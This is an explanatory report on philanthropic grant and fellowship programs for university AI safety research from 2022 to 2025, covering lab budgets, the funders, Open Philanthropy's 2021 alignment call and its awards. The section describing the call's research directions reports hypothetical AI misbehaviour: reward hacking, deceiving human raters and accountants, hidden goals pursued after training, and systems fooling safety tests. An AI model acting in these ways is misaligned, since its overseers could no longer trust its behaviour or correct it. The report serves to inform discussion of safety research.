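# Philanthropic Grant Programs for University AI Safety Research, 2022 to 2025

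## How philanthropic money reaches university research

Technical AI safety research, a separate field from AI policy, is scientific and engineering work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Between 2022 and 2025, a small number of philanthropic funders tried to draw university researchers into the field through open calls for proposals, grants to professors and fellowships for doctoral students. The main funders were Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), Schmidt Sciences and the Future of Life Institute. Universities have their own rules about who may accept a grant and how much of it the researcher can spend, so understanding these programs requires some knowledge of how laboratories are funded.

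### What a laboratory costs

A computer science laboratory is mostly a professor and the doctoral students and postdocs the professor can afford to employ. Doctoral students need roughly five years to complete a dissertation. Postdocs already hold a doctorate and stay for a few years before looking for a permanent post. The professor applies for money as principal investigator, the person who leads a funded project and answers for it. A new professor usually gets a start-up package from the university to set up the laboratory, and after that has to find grants. At most large American research universities, grants also cover the professor's summer pay.

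American universities spent $3.96 billion on research in computer and information sciences in fiscal year 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*. The federal government provided most of this, $2.60 billion. The universities themselves provided $857 million, businesses $188 million, and nonprofit organizations $110 million, which was under 3 percent of the total. The $40 million call for proposals that Open Philanthropy opened in 2025 is large compared with that nonprofit total, even allowing for grants that run over several years and may go abroad.

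In *Funding*, a chapter of advice for professors, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin works through a budget of $100,000 at 2022 prices:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| One doctoral student's salary for a year | $40,000 |
| Benefits, such as health insurance | $12,000 |
| Two conference trips | $3,981 |
| The student's tuition | $11,270 |
| Direct costs | $67,251 |
| Indirect costs | $32,749 |
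| Total | $100,000 |

Direct costs are spending tied to one project, such as salaries, computing and travel. Indirect costs, or overhead, are the share of a grant that the university takes for buildings, administration and other shared costs. Each American university negotiates an overhead rate with the federal government for federal grants. The Texas rate was 58.5 percent, but the university applies it only to part of the direct costs. Here the base excludes tuition and comes to $55,981, so overhead is about a third of the award. Foundations often pay less than the negotiated rate, or no overhead at all.

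In ordinary grant money, $100,000 supports one student for one year. Supporting a student through a dissertation costs about $500,000, and a group of ten students needs $1 million a year. Stipends also rise during a grant. Georgia Tech's *Planning Proposal Budgets* instructs professors to request $37,500 per student in 2026–27 and $45,500 by 2031–32.

The Texas budget contains nothing for computing, which is often hard for AI researchers to obtain. They train and run models on GPUs, specialized chips that they share on campus or rent from cloud companies. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 percent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Companies produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such models, identified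 none from academia.

It is less clear that a lack of chips holds academics back. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed more than four hundred AI researchers, and more of them said their choice of projects was limited by talent than by computing. Academics and industry researchers had similar concerns about computing. But that survey is the older of the two, and the computing used for notable models has been doubling about every five months. A grant that pays only for students may have suited the conditions CSET found better than those of 2025.

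### Who signs for the money

When a professor wins a grant, the university is the legal recipient. At the University of California, for example, an award for a sponsored project goes to a corporation, "The Regents of the University of California", which also takes on the award's obligations, according to the university's *Legal Authorities and Principles* (2011). The university's president has authority to accept grants and delegates much of it to the campuses, most recently in the *Delegation of Authority to Solicit and Accept or Execute Certain Extramural Grants* (2025). Under Ohio State's *Gift Agreement* (2024), an official with delegated authority, rather than a faculty member, must sign anything legally binding on the university's behalf.

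The university usually also wants input before an application is submitted. UC Santa Cruz required professors who wanted to answer one of Coefficient Giving's calls in 2026 to notify the campus office that deals with foundations and file an intake form before an internal deadline, according to its *Open call* (2026).

How a university handles an award depends on whether its legal form is a gift or a sponsored grant. A gift typically comes with a simple letter and few conditions, while a sponsored grant comes with a signed agreement, usually for specified work over a set period. Carnegie Mellon University's *Gift vs. Grant* gives fairly typical tests for telling them apart. A donor may direct a gift to a subject area and ask for a brief summary of results, but may not claim patents, restrict publication or expect unspent money back. The university will generally treat the award as sponsored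 if the funder wants detailed financial reports or the right to approve budget changes, and one such condition can be enough. The funder's name for the award does not determine how the university classifies it.

A gift is worth more to the laboratory than a sponsored grant of the same size, because universities charge overhead on sponsored grants and typically not on gifts. In the Texas example, a gift of $100,000 would pay for the same student for about a year and a half. The professor can also spend a gift more freely and without a deadline.

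### How a professor applies

A request for proposals, or open call, is a public invitation to apply for money on stated topics. Many calls begin with an expression of interest, a short first application that the funder uses to choose who may send a full proposal. In the safety programs, these were 300 to 500 words long. Coefficient Giving also used one, with a 500-word limit, in a 2026 biosecurity call. The National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of academic computer science, often asks for the full proposal immediately and then takes six to eight months to review it, according to the Texas professor. It accepts about a quarter of proposals.

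These foundations give away most of their money outside open calls. On an applicant page from about 2023, Open Philanthropy said it expected to find most grants through its own searching and networking and to fund very few unsolicited proposals. For each potential grant, a staff member would talk with the applicant and with other people, ask for documents and write up the case for colleagues. Schmidt Sciences does not accept unsolicited proposals outside its calls. A professor unknown to the funders' staff therefore had little chance of a grant until a call opened.

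Some philanthropic money is general support, which funds an organization as a whole rather than a single project. Nonprofit research organizations, which are charities that employ researchers outside universities, often rely on it.

### The three funders

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), but for most of its history it worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to the communications director of Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Its staff investigated and recommended grants, but another body usually made the payments, most often a fund under Open Philanthropy's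 name at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and sometimes Good Ventures itself. Many grants therefore appear on both Open Philanthropy's and Good Ventures' websites.

By November 2025 the partnership had given away more than $4 billion, mostly to causes unrelated to AI, such as malaria and farm animal welfare. Other donors contributed over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, partly because outsiders still thought it was the same organization as Good Ventures, and turned its programs into funds that other donors can join.

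Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt founded Schmidt Sciences in 2024 to combine their science giving. AI and advanced computing is one of its five areas, according to its *FAQs*. The organization grew out of their earlier one, Schmidt Futures, so a program now under the Schmidt Sciences name can date from 2022.

Unlike the other funders, the Future of Life Institute campaigns as well as making grants. Its founders in 2014 included the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, who helped to create Skype. Its money has come in a few large gifts. Elon Musk committed $10 million in 2015, and in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, donated shiba inu, a joke cryptocurrency. In MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026), Buterin recalled expecting the institute to get $10 million to $25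 million for the tokens, but said it got roughly $500 million. The figure is rough because it rests on his recollection, reported on a cryptocurrency exchange's news page. He also said that the institute had turned toward political advocacy, and the size of the gift does not show how much universities received.

### Before 2022

In the first half of 2015, the Future of Life Institute used Musk's money to run what Open Philanthropy considered the first formal open call in the field. Nearly 300 teams and individuals applied. On 1 July the institute announced 37 winners, who were to share about $7 million over up to three years (Kumar, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, 2015). The institute had planned to spend about $6 million. Open Philanthropy's staff, who worked with it on the evaluation, thought there were more good proposals than that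 would cover and added $1,186,000 (Good Ventures, *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*, 2015).

The winners included teams at Berkeley and Oxford, which worked on how AI systems could learn what people prefer, and Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon, who worked on getting systems to explain their decisions. Others studied economics or autonomous weapons, and one grant went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. The average grant was about $190,000, though some were surely much larger, since one project was a whole research center. At the Texas prices, the average grant would pay for just under two years of one student. A grant of that size could get a professor to try a safety project but could hardly keep a research group going.

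Open Philanthropy next funded an institution. In August 2016 it recommended $5,555,550 over five years to the University of California, Berkeley, for a new Center for Human-Compatible AI led by Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Russell already had other grants: about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, roughly $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, and roughly $280,000 from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Most of this money was already allocated or soon would be. Russell thought the center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually around $7 million a year. The grant averaged $1.1 million a year, enough to launch the center but less than he thought it could use. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote in *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016* (2016) that they knew of no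 other funder likely to provide substantial money soon.

A $200,000 supplement for graduate students and postdocs followed in November 2019, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. The center received a five-year renewal of $11,955,246 in January 2021, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. Together, the grants to this one center total about $17.7 million. Open Philanthropy had also been paying fellowships to selected doctoral students since 2018.

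### Why a funder might want universities

Open Philanthropy's grant to Berkeley illustrates some of the reasons to fund a university rather than a charity. Its staff expected a center to make it easier for researchers to learn about safety and perhaps build careers on it. They also hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would establish safety as an ordinary part of machine learning, and they chose Russell partly for his reputation in the field. A charity can hire researchers, but it usually cannot grant doctorates, and a new charity has no standing among established scientists.

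Coefficient Giving argues that companies will spend too little on safety because competition quickly rewards them for making their systems more capable, while the risks are uncertain and fall mostly on other people. Michael Belinsky, who leads the AI Safety Science program at Schmidt Sciences, called the field "underfunded by philanthropy, commercial AI labs, and the government" in the University of Illinois' *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*, though someone who runs a funding program might be expected to hold that view. Some of the neglected work suits universities well. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) gives the example of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, does not require the largest models, and produces the papers that academic careers depend on.

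Independence from AI companies is only a limited reason for foundations to fund university research. Concern about industry influence is reasonable. Technology companies control much of the data that scientists need to study their products, and they are also a major source of funding for that research, according to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025). *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports evidence that private dominance is already affecting what safety researchers investigate. But universities have industry ties too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reproduces a 2020 finding by Abdalla and Abdalla that the large majority of computer science faculty had at some point taken money from big technology companies or worked for one. A foundation grant can make it easier for a professor to turn down such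 money, but all three funders here also get their money from people who made their fortunes in technology.

### Programs from October 2021 to December 2026

- October 2021: Open Philanthropy publishes its first open call for technical safety research.
- 2022: Schmidt Futures starts AI2050, a fellowship program for individual scholars.
- 2022: The Future of Life Institute names its first Vitalik Buterin fellows.
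- 2023: The National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy open a joint program, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.
- November 2023: Open Philanthropy opens a call for tests of AI agents.
- Late 2023: AI developers and philanthropies set up the AI Safety Fund, as recorded in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.
- February 2025: Open Philanthropy opens its $40 million call.
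- February 2025: Schmidt Sciences announces its AI Safety Science program.
- Later in 2025: Schmidt Sciences joins an alignment research project led by the UK AI Security Institute.
- May 2026: Applications close for Schmidt Sciences' Science of Trustworthy AI call, listed in Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*.
- 2026: Coefficient Giving's technical safety team continues to take proposals and plan further calls, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

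## Open Philanthropy's first open call and its faculty grants, 2021 to 2024

Before its first open call in October 2021, Open Philanthropy made its grants to professors individually. In 2021, for example, it gave Percy Liang of Stanford $1.5 million over three years for safety research, following a grant in 2017, according to Good Ventures.

Two staff members, Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead, ran the call. They first posted an incomplete draft on the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work, and invited comments. One reader asked whether later calls would cover a wider range of AI methods. Open Philanthropy replied that the call was "an experiment for us" and that the staff did not yet know whether they would run more. Bergal posted the finished call on the forum LessWrong on 28 October 2021, under the title *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*.

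### Terms of the call

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* covered work on alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers intended. Projects had to work with deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, which underlies most modern AI. Anyone could apply, whether at a university, at a company or working alone. Applicants could request up to $1 million over up to two years. Open Philanthropy's draft had a cap of $750,000 and a deadline of 1 December. The final deadline was 10 January 2022, which the staff then extended by a week for everyone.

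At the Texas prices, $1 million would pay for five doctoral students for two years. A dissertation takes much longer than that, and Open Philanthropy did not plan to renew the grants. The staff would consider a longer term only where an outside rule required one. They might invite people who did outstanding work to apply for larger and longer grants, but a professor taking on a new student could not count on that.

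The call had no expression-of-interest stage. Applicants sent a CV, a budget, an estimate of how long the project would take and a description of two to five pages. The description had to set out the project's steps, what the applicants hoped to learn, and how the result could help prevent the failures that worried Bergal and Beckstead or otherwise make power-seeking AI systems less likely to take control from humanity. Most of the description could deal with the research itself, but the staff warned that they would examine the explanation of how it could reduce these risks critically, so an expert on neural networks who had never thought about power-seeking AI would have needed to read about it before applying.

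The staff planned to tell applicants by late February whether they had passed the first stage, then to ask some of them further questions or interview them, and to decide by late March. Successful applicants had to send Open Philanthropy a three-page progress report every six months and a final report.

In the draft application form, Open Philanthropy limited overhead at universities to 10 percent of direct costs, far below the rate Texas charges on federal grants. It also encouraged applicants to budget for more computing than academic grants usually cover. In the final call, it offered to pay for access to OpenAI's larger language models, which researchers could adapt to their own tasks for a fee.

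### What Open Philanthropy wanted to fund

Bergal and Beckstead began the call with their own reasons for concern, which they did not present as the view of Open Philanthropy as a whole. They thought it plausible that later this century AI systems would do most productive work more cheaply than people can. Developers might train such systems by having people rate their behavior, which could go wrong in several ways. The raters may be unable to judge very complex behavior, so a system could learn to look good to them while doing harm. Or a system may behave well throughout training but competently pursue some other goal in unfamiliar circumstances. Bergal and Beckstead asked for research in four directions that might help.

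Jacob Steinhardt, who runs a laboratory at Berkeley, wrote the description of research on measuring and forecasting risks. One such risk is reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who wrote a weekly newsletter on alignment, gave examples of what a project might measure, such as how much more human feedback a system needs as its tasks get harder, or how its behavior changes when amateurs give the feedback instead of experts. The gap between amateurs and experts stands in for a future in which people supervise systems that know more than they do.

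Shah liked this direction but did not think that measurements could make him highly confident in a system's safety, because a system with a bad goal might behave well until it had the chance to pursue that goal. In *Measuring and forecasting risks from AI*, Steinhardt responded to objections of this kind by arguing that researchers can already create small versions of such problems. For instance, they can have hurried crowd workers supervise a system and see whether it exploits their mistakes. He also thought that concrete examples of deception, growing more common in larger models, would convince skeptical researchers far more than further argument. These are good reasons to make the measurements, but they do not answer Shah's objection, since a system that was good enough at fooling people might pass the test.

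Only two researchers received grants for measurement: Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan and David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. Open Philanthropy did not publish the project titles. Wellman later contributed to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on what could go wrong when many AI systems interact, but it is unclear whether the grant was connected to it. Steinhardt had thought that high-quality research on measurement could use $10 million or more, while two grants at the usual cap would total $2 million. Good proposals may have been scarcer than he expected, or the staff may have preferred other work.

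Ajeya Cotra illustrated the direction on enhancing human feedback with a hypothetical powerful system trained to maximize quarterly profits. The easiest way to do so might be to steal money or deceive whoever keeps the accounts. Training the system on people's ratings of its actions instead would discourage obvious theft, but perhaps not theft through financial contracts too complicated for the raters to follow. They could mark down every action they did not understand, but the system would then be much less useful and might lose out to competitors' systems trained on profit.

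Researchers can study this problem on existing models by choosing raters who know less about a task than the model does. In one of Shah's examples, people train a model to translate between English and a language they do not know. Cotra was especially interested in having non-experts evaluate legal or medical advice, and in how quickly results improve as people put in more work. Seven professors, including Samuel Bowman of New York University, received grants for this research.

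Chris Olah wrote the call's section on interpretability, according to Bergal and Beckstead. He wanted researchers to turn networks back into algorithms people could understand, so that an auditor could catch safety problems nobody had anticipated. He favored finding out what individual neurons respond to, then tracing how the connections between them compute something. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes the tracing much harder. Scale was also a problem. Shah noted that the largest successful example so far involved about 50,000 parameters, the numbers a network adjusts during training, while a large language model can have more than 100 billion. Even so, he thought interpretability had the clearest route to making AI safer, because it might expose a system deliberately working against its users.

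David Bau of Northeastern University in Boston was one of six interpretability recipients. He and another recipient, Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel, helped write *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (October 2022), which describes a way to change many of the facts stored in a language model at once. For each fact, the researchers calculate what internal state at a chosen layer would make the model give the new answer. They then spread the change roughly equally across several layers, because edits tend to be more robust when each adjustment is small. A successful edit is some evidence that the researchers know where the model stores the fact. The paper appeared only six months after the awards, so the work had probably begun without the grant.

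Owain Evans wrote the direction on truthful and honest AI. He distinguished truthful systems, which avoid false statements, from honest systems, which assert only what they believe. A system that believes the Earth is flat is honest but not truthful if it says so, and truthful but not honest if it says the Earth is round in order to do well on a science quiz. Nobody is sure what it means for a language model to believe something, and Evans invited projects on the definitions as well as on tests and training methods. In one possible experiment, researchers would train a translation model to answer questions about German and Spanish honestly, then test whether it was also honest about French.

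Evans thought this could help with the rating problem in alignment. If a system reliably reported what its actions would lead to, people could consider its reports when rating those actions. Shah was more interested in the training methods, which he thought researchers could reuse to make AI systems follow other constraints.

Eight recipients, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked on truthfulness and honesty, more than on any other research direction. One explanation is that language researchers were already doing similar work. Evans pointed out the overlap with existing research on factual accuracy. That overlap would have made it easy for professors to enter the field, but also to collect safety grants for work they would have done anyway.

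### The awards of April 2022

Open Philanthropy announced the awards as a single total with a list of names, and has since revised both. The earliest version is Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, from 2022. The latest is Good Ventures' version, which has the same title and a total from May 2025.

| Version | Total | Recipients on the list | Recipients without an institution |
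|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2022 | $14,459,002 | 24 | 4 |
| Open Philanthropy, updated March 2024 | $15,700,072 | 23 | 0 |
| Good Ventures, updated May 2025 | $16,604,737 | 24 | 0 |

Twenty people appear in every version of the list. The four without an institution (Monte MacDiarmid, Kevin Wang, Gabriel Recchia and James Payor) appear only in 2022. By March 2024 Open Philanthropy had added Surya Ganguli of Stanford, Daniel Kang of Illinois and David Krueger of Cambridge. Belinkov joined the list later.

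Neither organization explains the changes. Open Philanthropy may have moved the four individuals' grants out of the total, or left the money in and removed only the names. The total rose by $1.24 million, and three new grants could come to as much as $3 million under the usual cap, so the figures fit either explanation. The later increase of $904,665 may be a single grant to Belinkov, since his was the only new name and the sum is a plausible size for one grant, but some of it could equally be extra money for people already on the list. Good Ventures still gives April 2022 as the date of the whole award, so it is unclear when the later recipients were told or paid.

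Dividing the latest total by 24 gives a rough average of $0.69 million. Neither organization has published individual sums for the call, and both introduce their lists with "Recipients include", so there may be unnamed recipients, which would make the true average lower. Still, the average was probably well over three times that of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 call, and enough to change what a laboratory worked on for a couple of years. At the Texas prices, $0.69 million covers about seven years of support for one student at the full overhead rate, or about nine with overhead at 10 percent of direct costs, as in the draft form. Spending on computing or a postdoc's salary would reduce either number.

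The success rate is unknown because Open Philanthropy did not publish the number of applicants. In the 2015 call, about one applicant in eight succeeded. Open Philanthropy may have turned away hundreds of people to choose its 24 recipients, or it may have funded most of the good proposals it received. These possibilities would suggest different things about whether a lack of money was holding back academic safety research in 2022.

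The recipients in the latest version of the list work at 21 institutions. Twenty are universities or, in McAllester's case, a small graduate institute, and the other is Peter Clark's employer, the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research organization. Four recipients were outside the United States, two of them in Canada. Chelsea Finn of Stanford received a grant that did not fit any of the four directions. Several recipients, such as David Blei of Columbia and Dan Klein of Berkeley, were well known for work in other parts of machine learning long before the call, so Open Philanthropy did reach beyond the small group of academics who already worked on safety. The list does not show how many recipients kept working on safety after the two years ended.

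### Later grants to the same professors

Bau is the clearest example of a recipient who later received more funding. In November 2022, seven months after the awards, Open Philanthropy recommended $562,128 over two years to Northeastern for his research on interpreting large language models. In September 2023 it added $116,072 for Sam Marks to take a postdoctoral position in his laboratory, according to Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. In 2024 it added another $1,095,017 over two years, according to Open Philanthropy. These three grants total $1.77 million, on top of whatever he received through the call. The 2024 grant alone exceeded the call's usual cap and looks like the larger follow-up that Bergal and Beckstead had said they might offer for outstanding work, although Open Philanthropy has not described how it chose him.

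The National Science Foundation (NSF) later awarded Northeastern a much larger grant, $9 million, for the National Deep Inference Fabric, with Bau, still an assistant professor, as principal investigator. The project is meant to let researchers across the country study the internal computations of very large models, which few universities have the computers to run. Open Philanthropy's grants may well have helped Bau build the group and produce the results that made such a project credible. But he was already doing interpretability research when he applied to the open call, and might have won the NSF grant without Open Philanthropy's support.

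Other recipients' later grants were much smaller and went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university research groups. In June 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $40,000 over three years for Bowman's project to develop a dataset and methods for language model alignment. The money went to the nonprofit rather than to New York University, according to Good Ventures. In September 2024 the nonprofit received $30,000 over three years to support Hadfield-Menell's group, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Algorithmic Alignment Group*. That followed other support in March 2024. Neither sum would pay a doctoral student for even one year, so the grants are better understood as help with a laboratory's incidental costs than as a continuation of the 2022 awards.

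### Grants to professors outside the call

Open Philanthropy also kept making individual grants to professors without an open call, in widely varying amounts. At Harvard, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas received $1 million over two years. According to Open Philanthropy, they planned to study how far large language models form an internal picture of the person they are talking to, and of themselves as something separate. The 2021 call had the same two-year term and normally capped requests at $1 million.

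Most of the other grants were smaller. Open Philanthropy gave Lionel Levine of Cornell $342,645 for work on alignment and safety, and gave Clark Barrett and a student, Scott Viteri, at Stanford $153,820 for alignment research. Daniel Brown of the University of Utah received $140,000 to work on ways to check how far an AI system shares human values, and Ben Levinstein of the University of Illinois received $80,000. Grants of this size would pay for one student for a year or two, or let a professor spend some time on a new subject without committing a laboratory to it.

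Anca Dragan's laboratory at Berkeley, which studies how AI systems and people interact, received $775,000. Open Philanthropy called this a gift but called the others grants. If Berkeley also treated the money as a gift, it probably took no overhead. Steinhardt, who had written the call's measurement direction, received $100,000 to run his own Berkeley laboratory. According to Open Philanthropy, that money went to Steinhardt himself, not to the university.

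In July 2023 (the date is from Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — Graduate Student Support*), Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 over four years to Princeton for two of Elad Hazan's doctoral students, Jennifer Sun and Xinyi Chen. They had been working on optimization algorithms, the mathematical procedures that adjust a model during training, and wanted to explore a move to alignment. The money covered research, teaching and course development. The four-year term suits a doctorate much better than the two years of the 2021 call. Open Philanthropy paid for the grant from a budget for building up the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks, so a total of its AI grants alone would omit it.

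These eight grants total about $3.1 million, and half were under $200,000. The list of grants to professors is incomplete, but it suggests that the typical grant outside the call was much smaller than the typical grant within it.

### Evaluation of the call

Open Philanthropy (2017) published a careful review of its part in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open call about a year and a half after the call's projects began. The staff asked whether the call had brought the benefits they expected, which projects existed because of Open Philanthropy's contribution, what those projects had achieved, and what the staff had learned.

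Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published anything similar about the 2021 call, although it was spending roughly fourteen times as much. The recipients do not appear to have evaluated the call together either. They sent their progress reports to Open Philanthropy, which had not committed to publishing them. Outsiders can look up what the 24 recipients published after April 2022, but not what they would have worked on without the money. To estimate that, someone would have to compare the recipients with similar professors whom Open Philanthropy turned down, and only Open Philanthropy knows who those professors are.

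Open Philanthropy's staff evidently thought open calls were worth repeating. In the 2025 call, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, they expected to spend roughly $40 million in five months, more than twice the 2021 call's total after three years of additions.

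## Fellowships for PhD students, 2018 to 2026

Open Philanthropy began paying doctoral students directly more than three years before it invited professors to apply for safety grants. Its Open Phil AI Fellowship chose five classes of students between 2018 and 2022. In 2021, the Future of Life Institute started the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship, named after the donor of the shiba inu tokens. Both programs selected individual students rather than professors' projects. They paid almost the same amount, but the institute was stricter about what its fellows could study and later asked them to make a commitment about where they would work afterwards.

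### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

*Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) advertised the last round to a mailing list for women in machine learning. Each year for up to five years, a fellow would receive a $40,000 stipend, tuition and fees, and $10,000 for travel, equipment and other research expenses. Open Philanthropy might renew the support after that. Current and incoming doctoral students could apply, even if they already had funding. Bergal posted the message on 15 October 2021, two weeks before the deadline and the same month she launched the open call for professors.

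Open Philanthropy looked for fellows with strong academic records and technical knowledge who reasoned carefully and wanted to build their research around how AI could change the world in the long run. It did not require them to work on safety, and gave them "a broad mandate" to decide which research would be most valuable. Open Philanthropy said its staff also wanted the fellows to become a community and planned to bring them together once or twice a year.

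| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Total | Average per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | over 180 | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | over 175 | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | over 380 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 5 | 397 | $1,300,000 | $260,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | not published | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |

The figures for 2018 and 2021 are uncertain. For 2018, Open Philanthropy gives the total in the table, but Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* gives $1,135,000. For 2021, Open Philanthropy announced four fellows and about $1 million, but profiled five people below the announcement. The table follows Good Ventures, which counts five fellows and $1.3 million. The extra $300,000 is about what one full fellowship costs, so a fifth student probably joined after Open Philanthropy wrote its announcement. All the totals are estimates, since tuition and exchange rates change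 over five years. The five classes total 41 fellows and about $9 million, a little over half of the latest total for the 2021 open call.

About one applicant in 26 succeeded in 2018, and about one in 80 in 2021. By comparison, about one in eight applicants to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 call succeeded. The fellowship's terms were generous and applicants did not need to have done any safety research, so many students may have applied mainly because it was a good fellowship. The low success rates therefore do not mean that hundreds of good safety students went without money.

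Some early fellows worked on subjects with no obvious connection to safety. Noam Brown, in the class of 2018, had built Libratus, the first AI system to beat top human players at no-limit poker. Aidan Gomez (2019) was looking for ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters, and Cody Coleman (2020) wanted to make good models cheaper to produce. Dan Hendrycks, also in the class of 2020, was already designing tests of how well a model's behavior fits human values.

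A crude measure of the change is how many of the short fellow profiles that Open Philanthropy published use the word "align" or a related word. None did in 2018, one did in each of the next three classes, and seven of eleven did in 2022. Open Philanthropy may have begun to choose more narrowly, or the students may simply have picked up the vocabulary. The Future of Life Institute also contributed to the change by sharing the cost of four of those seven fellowships.

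The fellowship did less to spread safety research to new places. Of the 41 fellows, 23 were at Stanford or Berkeley. In the class of 2022, five had an adviser who also received a grant from Open Philanthropy. Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan jointly advised one of the five, David Krueger advised two, and Percy Liang and Surya Ganguli advised one each. Students in these labs had good supervision and colleagues with similar interests, but their professors were already familiar with the field.

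### The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship

The Future of Life Institute first aimed its fellowship at people who would start a doctorate in 2022, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021). It soon opened the fellowship to existing students who would not otherwise have funding for safety work. Applicants could come from any country and study in any country (Gilgallon, *FLI October 2021 Newsletter*, 2021). The first deadline was 29 October 2021, the same day as Open Philanthropy's.

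The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* sets out terms that have barely changed. Fellows receive tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension, and a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada. They also receive $10,000 for research expenses, which the Berkeley center's announcement describes as yearly. The institute reimburses shortlisted applicants for application fees for up to five doctoral programs.

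Fellows must work on what the institute calls AI existential safety research. The institute defines an existential catastrophe as one that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, for example by causing human extinction. Research can qualify by analyzing how AI is most likely to cause such a catastrophe, or which kinds of research would make one less likely. A student might identify properties of AI systems that raise the risk and find ways to measure them.

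Technical work can also qualify if its success could help reduce the existential risk from AI to extremely low levels. The institute's examples include interpretability, to the extent that it helps people judge whether a system could behave catastrophically in situations that differ from its training. They also include research on giving systems objectives that do not reward them for deceiving their overseers or amassing resources.

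The institute values work on preventing collisions between self-driving cars or racial discrimination by software that predicts reoffending, but the fellowship does not automatically cover it. The fellowship also excludes research that only makes AI systems more competent. A student can get any of these topics accepted by showing a coherent plan for applying the work to existential risk. Still, Gomez would have had a hard time fitting his research on scaling into this definition, whereas Open Philanthropy's criteria left room for it.

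The Future of Life Institute lists 17 doctoral fellows: eight for 2022, two each for 2023, 2024 and 2025, and three for 2026. An earlier version of its *Technical PhD Fellowships* listed a third fellow for 2023, Yawen Duan, at Cambridge. The institute now lists Duan in the class of 2026, at Oxford, and does not explain the change.

Five of the institute's eight fellows in 2022 were also Open Phil AI Fellows: Cynthia Chen, Erik Jenner, Johannes Treutlein, Usman Anwar and Zhijing Jin. According to Open Philanthropy, the two funders split the cost equally. It describes the five as postdoctoral fellows, evidently by mistake, since all were doctoral students. Together, the two programs took on 14 different students in 2022 and no more than three in any later year.

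### What one fellow costs

At the Texas prices, a full fellowship costs $61,270 a year: the $40,000 stipend, $10,000 for research and $11,270 in tuition. Five years cost about $306,000 if the university charges no overhead, as is common for student support. Funding a dissertation through an ordinary grant costs more, at $500,000, mainly because of overhead.

Tuition matters a great deal. If a private university charged $50,000 a year, five years of the same fellowship would cost $500,000.

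Yet every class of Open Phil AI Fellows averaged less than $300,000 per fellow, mainly because many fellows did not need five years of support. Open Philanthropy paid students through the fifth year of the doctorate, according to *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, a listing by GradFund, the Rutgers University office that helps graduate students find funding. A student who won the fellowship at the end of the second year had three years left, which would cost about $184,000 at the Texas prices. Adam Gleave was already a fifth-year student at Berkeley when he joined the class of 2022, so he probably needed only about a year of support.

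The average for 2022 was also lower because three of the fellows were at Swiss universities, which charge very little tuition, and because the Future of Life Institute was paying half the cost of five of the eleven fellowships. If Open Philanthropy's total includes only its own share, the money paid for the equivalent of eight and a half fellows, at about $216,000 each.

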